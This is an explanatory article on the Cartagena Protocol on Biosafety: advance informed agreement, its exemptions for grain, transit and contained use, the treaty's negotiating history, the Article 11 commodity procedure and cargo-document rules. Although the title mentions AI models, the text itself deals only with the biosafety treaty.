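# What the Cartagena Protocol exempts from importer consent (grain, transit and contained use), and what the same exemptions would mean for AI models

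## What the Protocol requires before a first shipment

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty on the movement of living genetically modified organisms between countries. Before such an organism first enters a country for release into the environment, the exporting side must notify the importing state, which assesses the risk and decides whether to let the organism in. This procedure is called advance informed agreement (AIA). It does not apply to grain for eating or processing, organisms on their way to a third country, or organisms bound for a laboratory or similar enclosure.

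The Protocol supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty on the conservation and use of living nature, and only members of the Convention can join. It is named after the Colombian city of Cartagena, where governments had meant to conclude it, according to *An introduction to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2023), a training module from the United Nations Environment Programme. They adopted it in Montreal instead, on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. The Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's public online register of decisions, laws and risk assessments, lists 173 Parties, meaning the states that the treaty binds, plus the European Union, in *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia and Russia are not on the list;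 Canada and Argentina signed but never ratified.

The treaty's AIA procedure applies only to movements from one Party to another. The United States is not a Party, so the procedure does not cover modified seed shipped from there to Mexico. Article 24 still requires such trade to be consistent with the treaty's objective, and Mexico can impose the same requirements as AIA under its own law.

Article 1 of the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) states the Protocol's objective, which is to contribute to an adequate level of protection in the transfer, handling and use of modified organisms that may harm biological diversity, "taking also into account risks to human health". The article follows the precautionary approach of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty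 is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

### What counts as a living modified organism

The treaty's duties apply to living modified organisms (LMOs). Article 3 defines an LMO as a living organism with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. A living organism is any biological entity that can transfer or replicate genetic material, including sterile organisms, viruses and viroids (small infectious loops of RNA that attack plants). Modern biotechnology means either laboratory work on nucleic acids, such as recombinant DNA, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. Both count only if the technique overcomes natural barriers to reproduction or recombination and is not used in traditional breeding.

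Whether an organism meets the definition depends much more on how it was made than on what it is like. *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a commentary by Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues that the conservation union IUCN published in 2003, explains that changing a single nucleotide, one letter of the DNA, can be enough. This holds even if the organism looks and behaves as before, and even if nature could have produced the same genotype. If a breeder later crosses a modified plant with an ordinary one by conventional means, any offspring that carry the novel combination are also LMOs. But the commentary counts using radiation or chemicals to induce mutations as a traditional breeding method, so a plant bred that way is outside the treaty.

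An LMO must be living, which excludes many things that people commonly call genetically modified. A modified soybean is an LMO, but the refined oil pressed from it is not, since oil cannot transfer or replicate genes. Flour milled from modified maize is excluded for the same reason, as long as it contains no viable kernels. The negotiators also agreed to exclude naked DNA (DNA not bound to other biological molecules) and plasmids, the small DNA molecules that copy themselves inside a cell. A bacterium that carries an engineered plasmid is still an LMO. Annex III, on risk assessment, covers risks from processed materials that still contain detectable novel combinations of replicable genetic material, but no import procedure in the Protocol applies to a cargo of oil or flour.

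### From notification to decision

Under Article 8 the Party of export must notify the competent authority of the Party of import in writing before the organism moves, or require the exporter to do so. In practice the notifier is usually a company. Annex I lists fifteen items that the notification must contain. They include:

- the parent and donor organisms, and the habitats where the organism might persist or multiply;
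- the genetic change, the technique behind it and the traits that result;
- the intended use and the quantity;
- an existing risk assessment, with suggested methods for safe handling and disposal;
- the organism's legal status in the exporting state and, if that state has banned it, the reasons.

The Party of export must also have a law that obliges the exporter to give accurate information.

The Party of import then has ninety days from receipt to acknowledge the notification in writing. In the acknowledgement, it gives the date of receipt and states whether the notification appears complete and whether the case will follow Article 10 of the Protocol or its own biosafety law. Developed countries that already had such laws insisted on the option of using them. The domestic law must be consistent with the Protocol, though no body has the specific task of checking this. Mackenzie and colleagues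 expect it to include the core elements of the Protocol's procedure, including a scientific risk assessment and a predictable deadline.

Article 10 requires the importer to decide within 270 days of receiving the notification, including the 90 days allowed for acknowledging it. The importer may approve the import, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It may also ask for more information, in which case the days it spends waiting do not count, or extend the deadline by a period it must state. If an authority receives a notification on 1 March, it must acknowledge it by 30 May and decide by 26 November. If it asks the exporter for more data and waits 40 days, the deadline for the decision moves to 5 January.

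The Party of import must base its decision on a risk assessment. Under Annex III, the assessor first identifies any new characteristics of the organism that could do harm, then estimates how likely the harm is given how exposed the receiving environment would be, evaluates the consequences, combines likelihood and consequence into an overall estimate of risk, and recommends whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. The assessor compares the organism with its unmodified parent in the same environment and assesses each case separately. The Party of import is responsible for the assessment, but it may require the exporter to carry it out and the notifier to pay for it, which matters to a small ministry with no laboratory of its own.

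Two further provisions give the importer more discretion. Article 10(6) allows it to act despite scientific uncertainty about the extent of the possible harm, so it can refuse an import even when the risk assessment is inconclusive. Article 26 lets it consider some social and economic effects, especially those related to the value of biological diversity to indigenous and local communities, as long as it meets its other international obligations. The importer must give reasons for any decision other than unconditional consent.

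Under Article 12, the Party of import may change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information, but it must inform earlier notifiers and the Clearing-House within thirty days and explain why. The exporting side can request a review if circumstances have changed or new evidence has emerged, and the importer then has ninety days to reply with reasons.

### Silence and the ninety-day option

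Negotiators argued at length over what should happen when an authority misses a deadline. Under Articles 9(4) and 10(5), failing to acknowledge a notification or to decide on it does not imply consent. This rule protects states that lack the staff or expertise to answer in time.

It is less clear whether silence amounts to a refusal. Article 10 does not expressly prohibit moving an organism without written consent. Mackenzie and colleagues note that under Article 11, on grain, a missed decision does not imply "consent or refusal", whereas Article 10(5) rules out only implied consent. One could argue from this difference that silence under AIA does count as refusal. The answer matters little to the exporter, which has no authorisation under the Protocol to ship either way. An importer that stays silent appears to be in breach of its duty to decide.

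The Protocol does not specify whether a transboundary movement occurs when a shipment leaves one country or when it arrives in the other, and it does not expressly require the exporting state to hold cargo until the importing state answers. An exporter might load the ship first and hope for approval before it docks, at its own risk. Either country can close this gap through national law.

Under Article 10(2), the Party of import must tell the notifier in writing, within the first ninety days, whether the movement may proceed only after written consent or "after no less than ninety days without a subsequent written consent". The second option, in Article 10(2)(b), lets the shipment go ahead after the wait without further approval. This is consistent with the rule on silence because the importer has to choose that option in writing. If the authority never replies, the exporter cannot use the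 ninety-day route. The 270-day decision applies to the first option, which requires written consent.

### Which movement is the first

AIA applies before "the first intentional transboundary movement" of an LMO intended for release in the importing country, which the treaty calls "intentional introduction into the environment". Some negotiators had wanted AIA to apply to every shipment. The compromise leaves unclear which shipments count as the first.

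Suppose Kenya approves a modified maize seed from South Africa, and a year later a Brazilian company wants to send Kenya the same seed. The Brazilian shipment needs no new AIA decision if "first" means first into the importing country, but the procedure starts again if it means first between a given pair of states. The second reading draws on Article 3, which defines a transboundary movement as one "from one Party to another Party", so a new Party of export arguably makes a new first movement. Mackenzie and colleagues think the plain words of Article 7(1) favour the first reading, but they do not consider the question settled.

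The first reading also fits the purpose of the assessment better. An assessor mostly examines the organism and the receiving environment, which are the same whichever port the seed left from. The weakness of this reading is that Kenya has to know the Brazilian seed is the organism it approved. The Protocol gives Kenya two ways to protect itself. An approval under Article 10(3) must state how it applies to later imports of the same LMO, so Kenya can demand notice of each one or attach conditions. Article 12(4) also lets it require a new risk assessment for later imports. A careful authority can therefore remove most of the practical doubt in its first decision.

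The word "intentional" is also unclear. The Protocol does not settle whether an exporter who ships conventional seed, suspecting that a small share of modified seed has got into it, is making an intentional movement of an LMO. It also does not define "intentional introduction into the environment". The phrase plainly covers field trials, commercial planting, the release of modified fish and the deliberate release of microorganisms, but Article 7 does not specify whose intention counts. The exporter's side starts the procedure, yet the exporter will seldom control what happens to the organism after arrival.

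### Treaty scope and AIA scope

The Protocol covers more than the AIA procedure. Article 4 applies it to every LMO that could harm biological diversity, whether people are shipping it across a border, carrying it through a country, handling it or using it, while Articles 5 to 7 narrow the class of movements that need AIA. This difference in scope was a bargain between countries that wanted a broad treaty and countries that wanted a narrow one, which Mackenzie and colleagues call "innovative mathematics".

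An organism can therefore be exempt from AIA and still be subject to the rest of the Protocol. For example, a modified mouse can be shipped to a research laboratory without notification and decision under Articles 8 to 10 if the laboratory meets the importer's containment standards. The accompanying documents must still identify the mouse as an LMO, specify any requirements for safe handling and name the person and institution receiving it. If modified animals later escape, may cross a border and are likely to cause significant harm to biological diversity, Article 17 requires the state where they escaped to notify the states they might affect.

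Shipments after the first do not need the full procedure. The table lists the other ways a movement between Parties can avoid it.

| Way out | Provision | What no longer applies | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity use: food, feed or processing | Article 7(2) and (3) | AIA | A lighter procedure under Article 11 |
| Transit | Article 6(1) | AIA towards the state on the route | That state's right to regulate transport; AIA at the destination, where it is due |
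| Contained use | Article 6(2) | AIA, if the use meets the importer's standards | The importer's right to assess risk and set those standards |
| Pharmaceuticals for humans | Article 5 | The Protocol's rules on transboundary movement, if another international agreement or organisation addresses the product | The importer's right to assess risk before deciding on import |
| Collective finding of low risk | Article 7(4) | AIA for the organisms named in the decision | The rest of the Protocol |
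| Importer's waiver | Article 13(1)(b) | AIA for the imports it specifies | Adequate measures for safe movement |
| Importer's fast track | Article 13(1)(a) | The wait between notification and shipment | Notification with the Annex I information |
| Agreement between states | Article 14(1) to (3) | The Protocol's provisions on intentional movements made under the agreement | A level of protection no lower than the Protocol's |
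| Importer's domestic regulations | Article 14(4) | The Protocol's own procedure for specific imports | The importer's regulations, with notice to the Clearing-House |

The pharmaceutical exemption mostly covers genetically engineered vaccines, and the World Health Organization is the main outside body involved. The exemption does not cover veterinary medicines, or modified plants and animals used as raw material for drugs.

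Article 7(4) lets a meeting of the Parties exempt organisms it identifies as unlikely to harm biological diversity, but sets no standard of evidence for that finding. UNEP's 2023 list of exceptions to advance informed agreement contains only transit, contained use and commodities, which is weak evidence that this power has had little or no practical effect.

Article 13 lets an importing state announce through the Clearing-House that certain organisms may enter without AIA, or at the same time as the state is notified of the shipment. Article 14 lets groups of states trade under their own rules if these protect biological diversity at least as well as the Protocol does.

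## The argument for sorting organisms by intended use

A company's first shipment of modified maize from South Africa to Kenya needs an AIA decision if the maize is for sowing. It doesn't need one if the maize will be ground into feed, even though the kernels would grow equally well in a field. The Protocol sorts organisms by what people intend to do with them and takes little account of how dangerous they are. The exemptions for grain, transit and contained use all depend on sorting organisms this way.

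At the negotiators' first working session, in Aarhus, Denmark, in July 1996, Switzerland suggested that advance informed agreement should cover only organisms intended for use in the environment, and New Zealand and the United States supported it. After remarks by Australia and the EU, delegates also discussed the alternative of grading organisms by risk, according to *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2003 record of the negotiations, compiled by the environmental law group FIELD. That idea remains mainly in Article 7(4), which came from a Japanese proposal and lets the Parties exempt organisms they jointly find to be low-risk. Grading by risk would have required governments to agree on which organisms are dangerous. Intended use is easier to establish because it usually appears in the sales contract.

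The argument for sorting by intended use has five premises:

1. The treaty exists to protect biological diversity.
2. An organism can harm biological diversity only if it enters the environment.
3. Nobody intends grain, laboratory organisms or organisms in transit to enter the environment of the country concerned.
4. Intention predicts well enough whether an organism will enter.
5. Applying AIA to bulk grain would burden trade more than it would protect nature.

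A government could accept some of these exemptions and reject others. The EU, for example, wanted to exclude transit and contained use but would not commit to a position on grain.

### The negotiating groups

A working group led by Veit Koester of Denmark met six times between 1996 and February 1999. Its last meeting, in Cartagena, came immediately before a conference that was supposed to adopt the treaty, and five negotiating groups formed there.

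| Group | Members | Position on grain |
|---|---|---|
| Miami Group | Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay | No AIA |
| Like-Minded Group | China and the developing countries of the G-77, except Argentina, Chile and Uruguay | AIA before the first shipment of any LMO, but an importer may waive it for grain |
| European Union | Its member states | The first meeting of the Parties should decide how AIA applies |
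| Compromise Group | Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland, later joined by New Zealand and Singapore | A separate procedure |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Countries of the region | AIA for all LMOs, with a separate paragraph on grain |

The Miami Group, an alliance of rich and developing countries that exported grain, helped to write the Protocol's exemptions. At least four of its six members never joined the treaty.

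The disagreement over contained use was older. In 1997 Canada, Norway, Switzerland and the EU suggested leaving contained use out of the treaty altogether, while most developing countries wanted it to cover every intended use. Later that year, the EU also proposed excluding transit.

### The premises and the objections to them

The negotiating mandate supports the premise that the treaty exists to protect biological diversity. In November 1995 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called for a protocol on modified organisms that might harm biological diversity, focusing specifically on movement across borders. Several governments wanted the treaty to cover more than that. The African group's draft preamble referred to social and economic welfare, and Norway and the EU wanted the treaty's scope to mention risks to human health. If the treaty also protects health, exempting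 food looks odd, because eating modified organisms exposes people to them most directly.

Switzerland answered this kind of objection by proposing to limit the Protocol to safety issues that complement existing agreements, particularly those of the World Trade Organization, and leave the social and economic effects of biotechnology to other forums. The final text includes human health in the assessment but gives it lower standing than biological diversity, so the premise still holds, though less strongly.

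The claim that an organism must enter the environment to do harm is strong as biology. A plant that never leaves a sealed growth chamber cannot crowd out wild plants or cross with them. But trade in an organism can also have economic effects, whether or not the organism escapes. Cheap imported maize could drive farmers out of business, and the local varieties they maintain might disappear with them, even if no imported kernel germinated. Developing countries had concerns of this general kind. When Canada and the United States asked the Secretariat in 1997 to study the scale of trade in modified commodities, the G-77 and China asked for four more studies, on the social and economic implications of biotechnology and on the effects of modified organisms on animals, fisheries and indigenous farming. The Swiss proposal would have sent the economic questions elsewhere, which would settle who deals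 with such harm but would not show that the harm requires an organism to enter the environment.

Whether anyone intends an organism to enter the environment depends on whose intention counts. Transit is a fairly simple case, since the cargo is supposed to leave the country again. A laboratory plans to keep its organisms inside, but delegates at Cartagena argued about exempting contained use before they had agreed on a definition of it. Norway had proposed an annex on national measures for contained use. It withdrew the proposal at Cartagena but maintained that the treaty should oblige Parties to guarantee safety.

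Grain is a harder case because it is often resold. An exporter may sell a cargo for milling, but a farmer may later buy a sack of it at a market and plant it. Many developing countries raised this possibility at Cartagena. An exporter can reply that it has no control over the farmer, whereas the importing state can ban the planting of unapproved seed. This division of responsibility is reasonable if the state has such a law and inspectors to enforce it.

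The most important disagreement was over how well an organism's intended use predicts whether it will enter the environment. According to a summary by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which does not name the countries, some developed countries argued that organisms for human or animal consumption "would not pose a significant threat to biodiversity". A proposal by the two co-chairs of the sub-group on AIA also distinguished the risk of commodity LMOs from that of organisms for deliberate release. Many developing countries replied that grain could spill or be planted, so AIA should apply to all LMOs.

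Both sides could be right about the facts. Suppose a ship carries 50,000 tonnes of maize. At about 0.3 grams a kernel, that is roughly 170 billion kernels. If only one in a million falls on open soil, almost all the maize is still used as intended, but about 170,000 living seeds have entered the environment. How many grow, and whether the plants do any harm, depends on the crop and the place. To support their premise, the exporters therefore need evidence about what happens to spilled seed as well as evidence that spills are rare.

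Delegates raised another difficulty in Montreal in January 2000, while discussing how cargo documents should identify modified grain. Some said that nobody could know a shipment's final destination or exactly how much modified material it contained, so it was unclear what the documents should have to state. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000), a daily account of the talks, does not identify the speakers. If they were right, a declaration of intended use is weaker evidence than the exemption assumes. An exporter could answer that most of any bulk maize cargo goes to mills and feedlots whichever port it lands in, which is probably true, but the objection concerned the grain that goes elsewhere.

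### The burden on trade

The Miami Group insisted that the procedure for grain "must be workable" and should take more account of domestic legislation. AIA allows an importer 270 days to decide, which is a long wait for grain traders. But on 17 February 1999 delegates agreed that AIA would apply only to the first movement of an organism. A country would then decide once for each modified variety rather than for each cargo, so AIA for bulk grain would be much less burdensome than it sounds.

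Grain handlers mix the harvests of many farms, so once farmers in an exporting country start to grow a new modified variety, it can turn up in almost any cargo. An importing country that has not yet decided whether to accept the variety might hold up shipments that otherwise contain only approved grain. Keeping the new variety separate would avoid this but would cost money.

The claim that AIA would cost more than the value of what it protected was plausible, but negotiators had no official estimate of either amount. The Secretariat never wrote the study of commodity trade that Canada and the United States had requested, or the four studies that the G-77 and China wanted. Instead, it organised two roundtables in October 1997, one on commodities and one on social and economic implications.

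The Like-Minded Group also had an answer that did not depend on the figures. Its proposal let importers waive AIA for grain, so a country that found the procedure too costly could drop it. The text the Miami Group supported also gave importers a choice, since each state could require a similar procedure under its own law. But if the importing state did nothing, grain would wait under the Like-Minded proposal, whereas it could be shipped under the text the Miami Group supported.

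The difference matters little to a country with a working biosafety agency, which can choose either arrangement. It matters much more to a country with no biosafety law and only a few officials to write one, because that country may well do nothing for years. Much of the argument over grain was about which rule should apply to such countries until they act.

Transit raised a simpler problem, the burden of notification. A ship may call at several ports, and a duty to notify would involve every country on its route. Some delegations wanted the exporting Party to obtain each transit state's consent, even if that state had not joined the treaty. The United States thought a separate article on notifying transit states was unnecessary. Delegates deleted the draft article in August 1998, reasoning that other articles could cover the matter, and at Cartagena they decided not to add the duty to the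 general article on notification.

### From growth to introduction

The draft that went to Cartagena listed organisms for contained use both among those that needed AIA and among those that did not. Koester tried to break the deadlock with his own compromise text, which applied AIA to the first movement of organisms "destined for growth, reproduction and propagation in the environment". A revised version replaced these words with "intentional introduction into the environment" and specified that the phrase did not refer to organisms for food, feed or processing.

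The revised wording describes what a person does with the organism, rather than what the organism will do after it arrives. In one respect this widened AIA. A sterile modified fish cannot reproduce, so a lawyer could have argued that Koester's first phrase did not cover it, but releasing it is plainly an intentional introduction. Under the first wording, an importer could also have claimed that maize was "destined for growth" if everyone knew that farmers would plant some of it. The revised text rules out that claim because it excludes, by definition, grain intended for food, feed or processing.

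The Cartagena conference could not agree on Koester's text or on any of the groups' alternatives, and suspended its work. Its president, the Colombian minister Juan Mayr, continued the talks informally. In Vienna in September 1999, the Compromise Group presented a paper proposing a separate international procedure for grain instead of just a reference to domestic law. All the groups agreed to consider it, though the Like-Minded Group insisted that the procedure be as robust as AIA.

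Mayr's draft of 21 December 1999 turned the idea into a procedure. A government that approved a modified crop for its own market would inform the others through the Biosafety Clearing-House. Each would then have 90 days to respond. It could announce that its own law governed imports of the crop or that it would decide under the Protocol, and it could also ask for more information or technical help. After 270 days, the grain could move to every Party that had not responded.

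Under this draft, silence would have counted as consent, the opposite of the rule for seed. After a fixed date, exporters could have shipped to any country that had not responded. The Miami Group was broadly satisfied. The Like-Minded Group objected to implied consent, and so did the Compromise Group, whose paper had started the work on a separate procedure.

The final text drops the 270-day rule, and under Article 11 a missed decision on grain implies neither consent nor refusal. Some delegates in Montreal had complained that a flat ban on implied consent was too prescriptive, because a country's own law might allow it, so negotiators added "unless otherwise specified by the Party".

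### Transit and contained use in the last week

Koester's text had exempted transit and contained use from most of the treaty. Only a few articles applied to them, including those on general duties, accidental movements across borders, and handling and documents. The Miami Group questioned whether even the handling article should apply to transit. The Like-Minded Group wanted both the treaty and AIA to cover contained use.

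In Vienna the Like-Minded Group changed its approach and proposed a single sentence that would bring all potentially harmful LMOs within the treaty, with any exceptions in later articles. Under this proposal, an importer could choose not to apply AIA to organisms for research in containment, but exporters would have to give notice of transit. The proposal separated the treaty's scope from its consent requirement and made a settlement possible when the talks moved to Montreal.

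On 23 January 2000 a contact group accepted the single sentence on scope, though its reference to transit was still disputed. Informal talks the next day dealt with the practical difficulties of notifying transit states. By 26 January negotiators had a new Article 6, which kept transit and contained use inside the treaty but exempted them from advance informed agreement. A day later they still had not settled whether the text should acknowledge a state's right to allow or prohibit transit. The adopted article preserves the right of a Party "to regulate the transport" of living modified organisms through its territory.

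The conference adopted the Protocol at 4:50 a.m. on 29 January. The last dispute was over the documents that must accompany grain. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that this surprised some delegates, who had expected the talks to end on a larger question such as the precautionary principle.

### The bargain

The adopted text, annexed to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* (2000), gave the Like-Minded Group the broad treaty it wanted and the Miami Group a narrow consent procedure that excludes grain, transit and contained use. In 1997 the EU had proposed leaving transit and contained use out of the treaty, but the adopted text exempts them only from the consent procedure. Negotiators also did not adopt the EU's proposal to leave the grain question to the first meeting of the Parties. The European Commission's *Proposal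 for a Council Decision on the signature* (2000) still claimed that the European side had achieved "all its main objectives", but the Commission was asking ministers to authorise signature and so had reason to present the outcome as a success.

Both sides could accept the bargain because the exemptions leave national powers in place. Article 6 reserves rights to transit states and importers, Article 11(4) allows a state to decide on grain under domestic law, and Article 2(4) adds a general right to protect biological diversity more strictly than the Protocol does. An exemption therefore removes the exporter's treaty duty to seek consent, but the importing state can impose a similar duty itself.

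Article 2(4) lets a government adopt stricter protection than the Protocol requires, provided it respects its other international obligations, including any under trade agreements. A government that expects farmers to plant imported maize can therefore require a risk assessment before any maize arrives. This partly answers the objection that an organism's intended use is a poor guide to where it ends up. But the government needs a law and staff to require assessments, and the Protocol's preamble recognises "the limited capabilities of many countries".

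## The lighter procedure for grain: Article 11 and cargo documents

Under AIA, an exporter writes to one government about one organism and waits for an answer. The Article 11 procedure for commodity LMOs starts when a country approves a modified crop for its own use. That country posts a notice on the Biosafety Clearing-House, and every other Party has to find it and decide whether to restrict the crop. Mackenzie and colleagues contrast this multilateral exchange of information with the "bilateral" AIA procedure and note that Article 11 puts the onus on the importer.

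Besides bulk maize and soybeans, Article 11 covers, for example, modified tomatoes sold for eating and organisms that a factory turns into plastics or oils, as long as they are alive when they cross the border. Mackenzie and colleagues think the word "direct" in "direct use as food or feed" suggests that nobody may put the organism to another use first. Imported maize that a farmer sows counts as seed and needs AIA, even if the farmer sells the harvest to a mill.

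### What the approving country posts

Under Article 11(1), in the text from the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a Party that makes a final decision on the domestic use of a modified crop, "including placing on the market", must inform the others within fifteen days. The duty covers crops that may be exported for food, feed or processing, but not decisions on field trials. Because the fifteen days run from the decision, a company can lawfully start selling the crop before other governments hear about it.

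Annex II lists eleven items that the notice must include, among them the applicant, the responsible authority, the genetic change, the parent and donor organisms, the approved uses, advice on safe handling and a risk assessment report. Most of this also appears in an AIA notification. The main difference is that the notice does not name an importer, a date or a quantity, because no particular shipment exists yet.

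An importing government therefore gets a risk assessment without asking for one, but the assessment usually covers the approving country's environment. For example, an assessor in South Africa, which has no wild relatives of maize, has little reason to study whether a modified variety would cross with them. Officials in Mexico, where wild relatives do grow, would need to study this themselves.

Like the AIA procedure, Article 11(2) calls for a legal requirement that the information provided be accurate. Article 11(3) lets any Party ask the responsible authority for more information but sets no deadline for a reply.

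A Party that tells the Secretariat in advance that it has no access to the online Clearing-House must receive the information in writing. Mackenzie and colleagues say this presumably extends to countries with poor or unreliable access, and advise those countries to notify the Secretariat as soon as the Protocol enters into force.

A country that approves a crop must post a notice of the decision, even if it doesn't grow the crop. Under Article 9 of EU Regulation 1946/2003, in the chapter *Exports of GMOs to Third Countries*, the Commission or the member state that made the decision must post the notice within fifteen days. The article covers placing on the market as well as other uses. The EU may therefore have to post a notice about a soybean that it only imports, if traders might later sell some of the beans abroad. When a crop comes from a country outside the treaty, this could be the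 first notice that any Party has to post.

Article 11 does not require the exporter to tell the importing country anything. A trader can ship a newly approved maize there without notifying its government, unless that country's own rules require notice.

### What the importing country can do

Article 11(4) lets a Party decide on imports of commodity LMOs under its own regulatory framework, as long as that framework is consistent with the Protocol's objective. The article sets no other procedural conditions. A government can require notification, a risk assessment and written approval before the first cargo. For the exporter, this would be very close to AIA. Several countries already had such laws when Mackenzie and colleagues wrote their commentary in 2003.

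Under Article 11(5), each Party must post any laws, regulations and guidelines that apply to these imports, so a grain trader can check them before signing a contract. The treaty does not specify a language or format, so the trader may be unable to read what is posted.

Some countries have no such law. If they are developing countries or have economies in transition, Article 11(6) lets them declare through the Clearing-House that they will decide whether to allow a commodity LMO before its first import. They must base the decision on a risk assessment under Annex III and make it within a predictable period of at most 270 days. Mackenzie and colleagues think a country with ordinary plant quarantine rules but no biosafety law can still make the declaration, and they advise it to name the authority that exporters should contact.

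A country can make the declaration with a single notice, but it may then struggle to do what it has promised. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), 109 of the Protocol's 166 Parties at the time had answered a survey on biosafety by February 2014. Of those, 66 reported that they had never carried out a risk assessment of an LMO, and 23 reported that they had no operational biosafety framework. Some of those countries have probably gained experience since.

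Article 11(6) also does not specify when the 270 days begin, or expressly let the importer extend or pause the period while it waits for information, as it could under AIA. Annex III mainly deals with organisms released into the environment, whereas people will eat this maize. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that an assessor may need to add food safety methods, such as those of the Codex Alimentarius, the international body that sets food standards.

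A country's declaration under Article 11(6) concerns an organism "on which information has been provided under paragraph 1". If the approving country never posts its notice, an exporter could argue that the declaration does not yet apply to that crop. The importer could reply that no exporter should benefit from a government's failure to post a required notice. The importer's argument is more sensible, but the text does not settle the matter.

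If a country makes the declaration and then misses its deadline, its silence implies neither consent nor refusal under Article 11(7). Mackenzie and colleagues assume that the negotiators added "or refusal" for a reason, but find its practical effect unclear. The importing country can remove the doubt by specifying in its declaration that no grain may enter without written approval.

The remaining paragraphs apply to every importer. Article 11(8) repeats AIA's rule on scientific uncertainty. The negotiators fought hard over that wording for AIA, then copied it into Article 11 without further debate. Article 11(9) lets a Party indicate that it needs money, technical help or training, and obliges the Parties to cooperate to meet those needs. It does not specify whom the Party should tell.

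### The same maize in three countries

Suppose South Africa approves a new modified maize on day 0 and posts the notice on day 15, the last day allowed. Three importing countries, all of them developing countries and Parties, receive a seed company's notification on day 30. Farmers in South Africa also grow the maize, and the first cargo of grain is ready to load on day 240.

One of the importing countries has a biosafety law that gives its authority 180 days to decide on an application to import modified grain. A grain trader applies there on day 30. A second country has no such law but has made the declaration under Article 11(6). The third has neither a law nor a declaration.

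| Importing country | Maize sent as seed | Maize sent as grain |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety law | Acknowledgement by day 120; decision by day 300, or by the deadline in its own law | Decision by day 210 under its own law |
| Declaration only | Acknowledgement by day 120; decision by day 300 | Decision within 270 days of an unspecified starting point |
| Neither | Acknowledgement by day 120; decision by day 300 | No decision required; the ship can leave on day 240 |

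The treaty's rules for seed are much the same everywhere, but the grain trader's position varies a lot by country. In the country with a law, the authority should decide thirty days before the cargo is ready. In the country with only a declaration, the deadline is day 285 if the period starts with South Africa's notice, day 300 if it starts when the trader writes to the authority on day 30, and day 510 if it starts when the cargo is ready. The ship might wait 45 days or 270 days, depending on how officials read a sentence that gives no starting date.

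In the last country, nothing in the Protocol stops the grain. The trader does not have to notify the government, wait for a fixed period or obtain a decision. South Africa's notice has been on the Clearing-House since day 15, but it does not affect the cargo unless somebody in the importing country reads it and acts. Without a decision from the authority, the same kernels can enter as grain but not as seed.

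This country can still stop the ship under plant health or customs law, if those laws allow it, or pass a biosafety law before the cargo arrives, though writing one in that time would be difficult. A declaration would be much quicker, but the country has to make it before the first cargo of this maize arrives, because it concerns the decision "prior to the first import". After that, the country would have to use its domestic law to restrict later shipments of the same maize.

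A government may also choose to have neither. A country that depends on imported maize during droughts could reasonably decide against a procedure that might hold up a ship for nine months. The treaty treats that government the same as one that has not yet acted. For a country that wants control but lacks the staff, making the declaration seems better than doing nothing. If it misses the 270-day deadline, exporters may complain, but its silence will not count as consent.

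### "May contain" and "contains"

The importing government may get its first direct information about a particular shipment from the cargo documents. Article 18(2)(a) requires Parties to take measures so that these documents state that the cargo "may contain" LMOs and that the LMOs are not for intentional introduction into the environment. The documents must also give a contact point for further information.

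According to Garton, Falkner and Tarasofsky (2006), negotiators inserted "may contain" as a concession to exporters, who feared that identifying every LMO in a shipment would be impracticable and commercially unviable. The phrase also made exporters less likely to face proceedings for non-compliance. A laboratory can check a statement that a cargo contains a particular variety, but it is almost impossible to disprove a statement that the variety may be there.

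Article 18(2)(a) left the detailed requirements to a later decision, due by 11 September 2005, two years after the Protocol entered into force. The Parties tried to agree on them in Montreal that year, but Brazil and New Zealand broke the consensus, according to Ecolomics International's *MOP-3'06 Curitiba, Brazil*.

They tried again in Curitiba, Brazil, in March 2006. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates discussed how much detail the documents should give, how the exporter's intentions were relevant, and how to treat "adventitious presence", meaning small amounts of modified material that enter a cargo by accident. They reached agreement at 9:30 on the Friday evening. Gret (2021), a French development organisation, writes that Brazil changed its position at the meeting.

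The result was decision BS-III/10, which appears in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Handling, transport, packaging and identification of living modified organisms*. If the identity of the LMOs in a shipment is known "through means such as identity preservation systems", the documents must state that the shipment contains LMOs for food, feed or processing. Otherwise, they must state that it may contain one or more such LMOs.

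The decision does not define an identity preservation system. Third World Network (2006), an advocacy group that wanted stricter documents, understood the term to mean segregation and testing. A grain company might, for example, buy one variety from selected farms, keep it in its own silos and test it before loading. The group also pointed out that the phrase "means such as" is broad enough to include other ways of knowing what a cargo contains. On this reading, an exporter that had no formal system but held a laboratory report identifying the contents could not write "may contain".

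That is the better reading of the words, but it does not require an exporter to find out what is in the hold. A company that separates its grain has to make the more definite statement, but it can make the vaguer one if it mixes the grain. If a definite statement makes the cargo harder to sell, the rule gives the company a reason not to test.

Under either option, the documents must include:

- a statement that the LMOs are not intended for introduction into the environment;
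- their common, scientific and, where available, commercial names;
- the code of each transformation event or, where available, its unique identifier;
- the internet address of the Clearing-House.

The cargo documents must also include a contact point, which can be the exporter, the importer or a government-designated authority. A commercial invoice can include all this information, so the exporter does not need a separate biosafety document. The Parties agreed to consider later whether one was necessary.

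A transformation event is a single insertion of new genetic material into a plant's DNA. Breeders can put the same gene into maize twice and get two events, because the DNA ends up in different places. A unique identifier is a short code for an event. For example, the maize known as MON 810, which produces its own insecticide, has the identifier MON-00810-6. An official who finds this code on an invoice can look up the event on the Clearing-House, which would not be possible with only a name like "yellow maize".

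The decision's requirements cover only LMOs that are in commercial production and authorised under domestic rules, so they do not deal with an experimental variety that gets into the grain supply by mistake. The decision also sets no threshold for accidental traces. But it requires the documents to comply with the importing country's own requirements, so a government can set a threshold or insist on the word "contains" in its national law.

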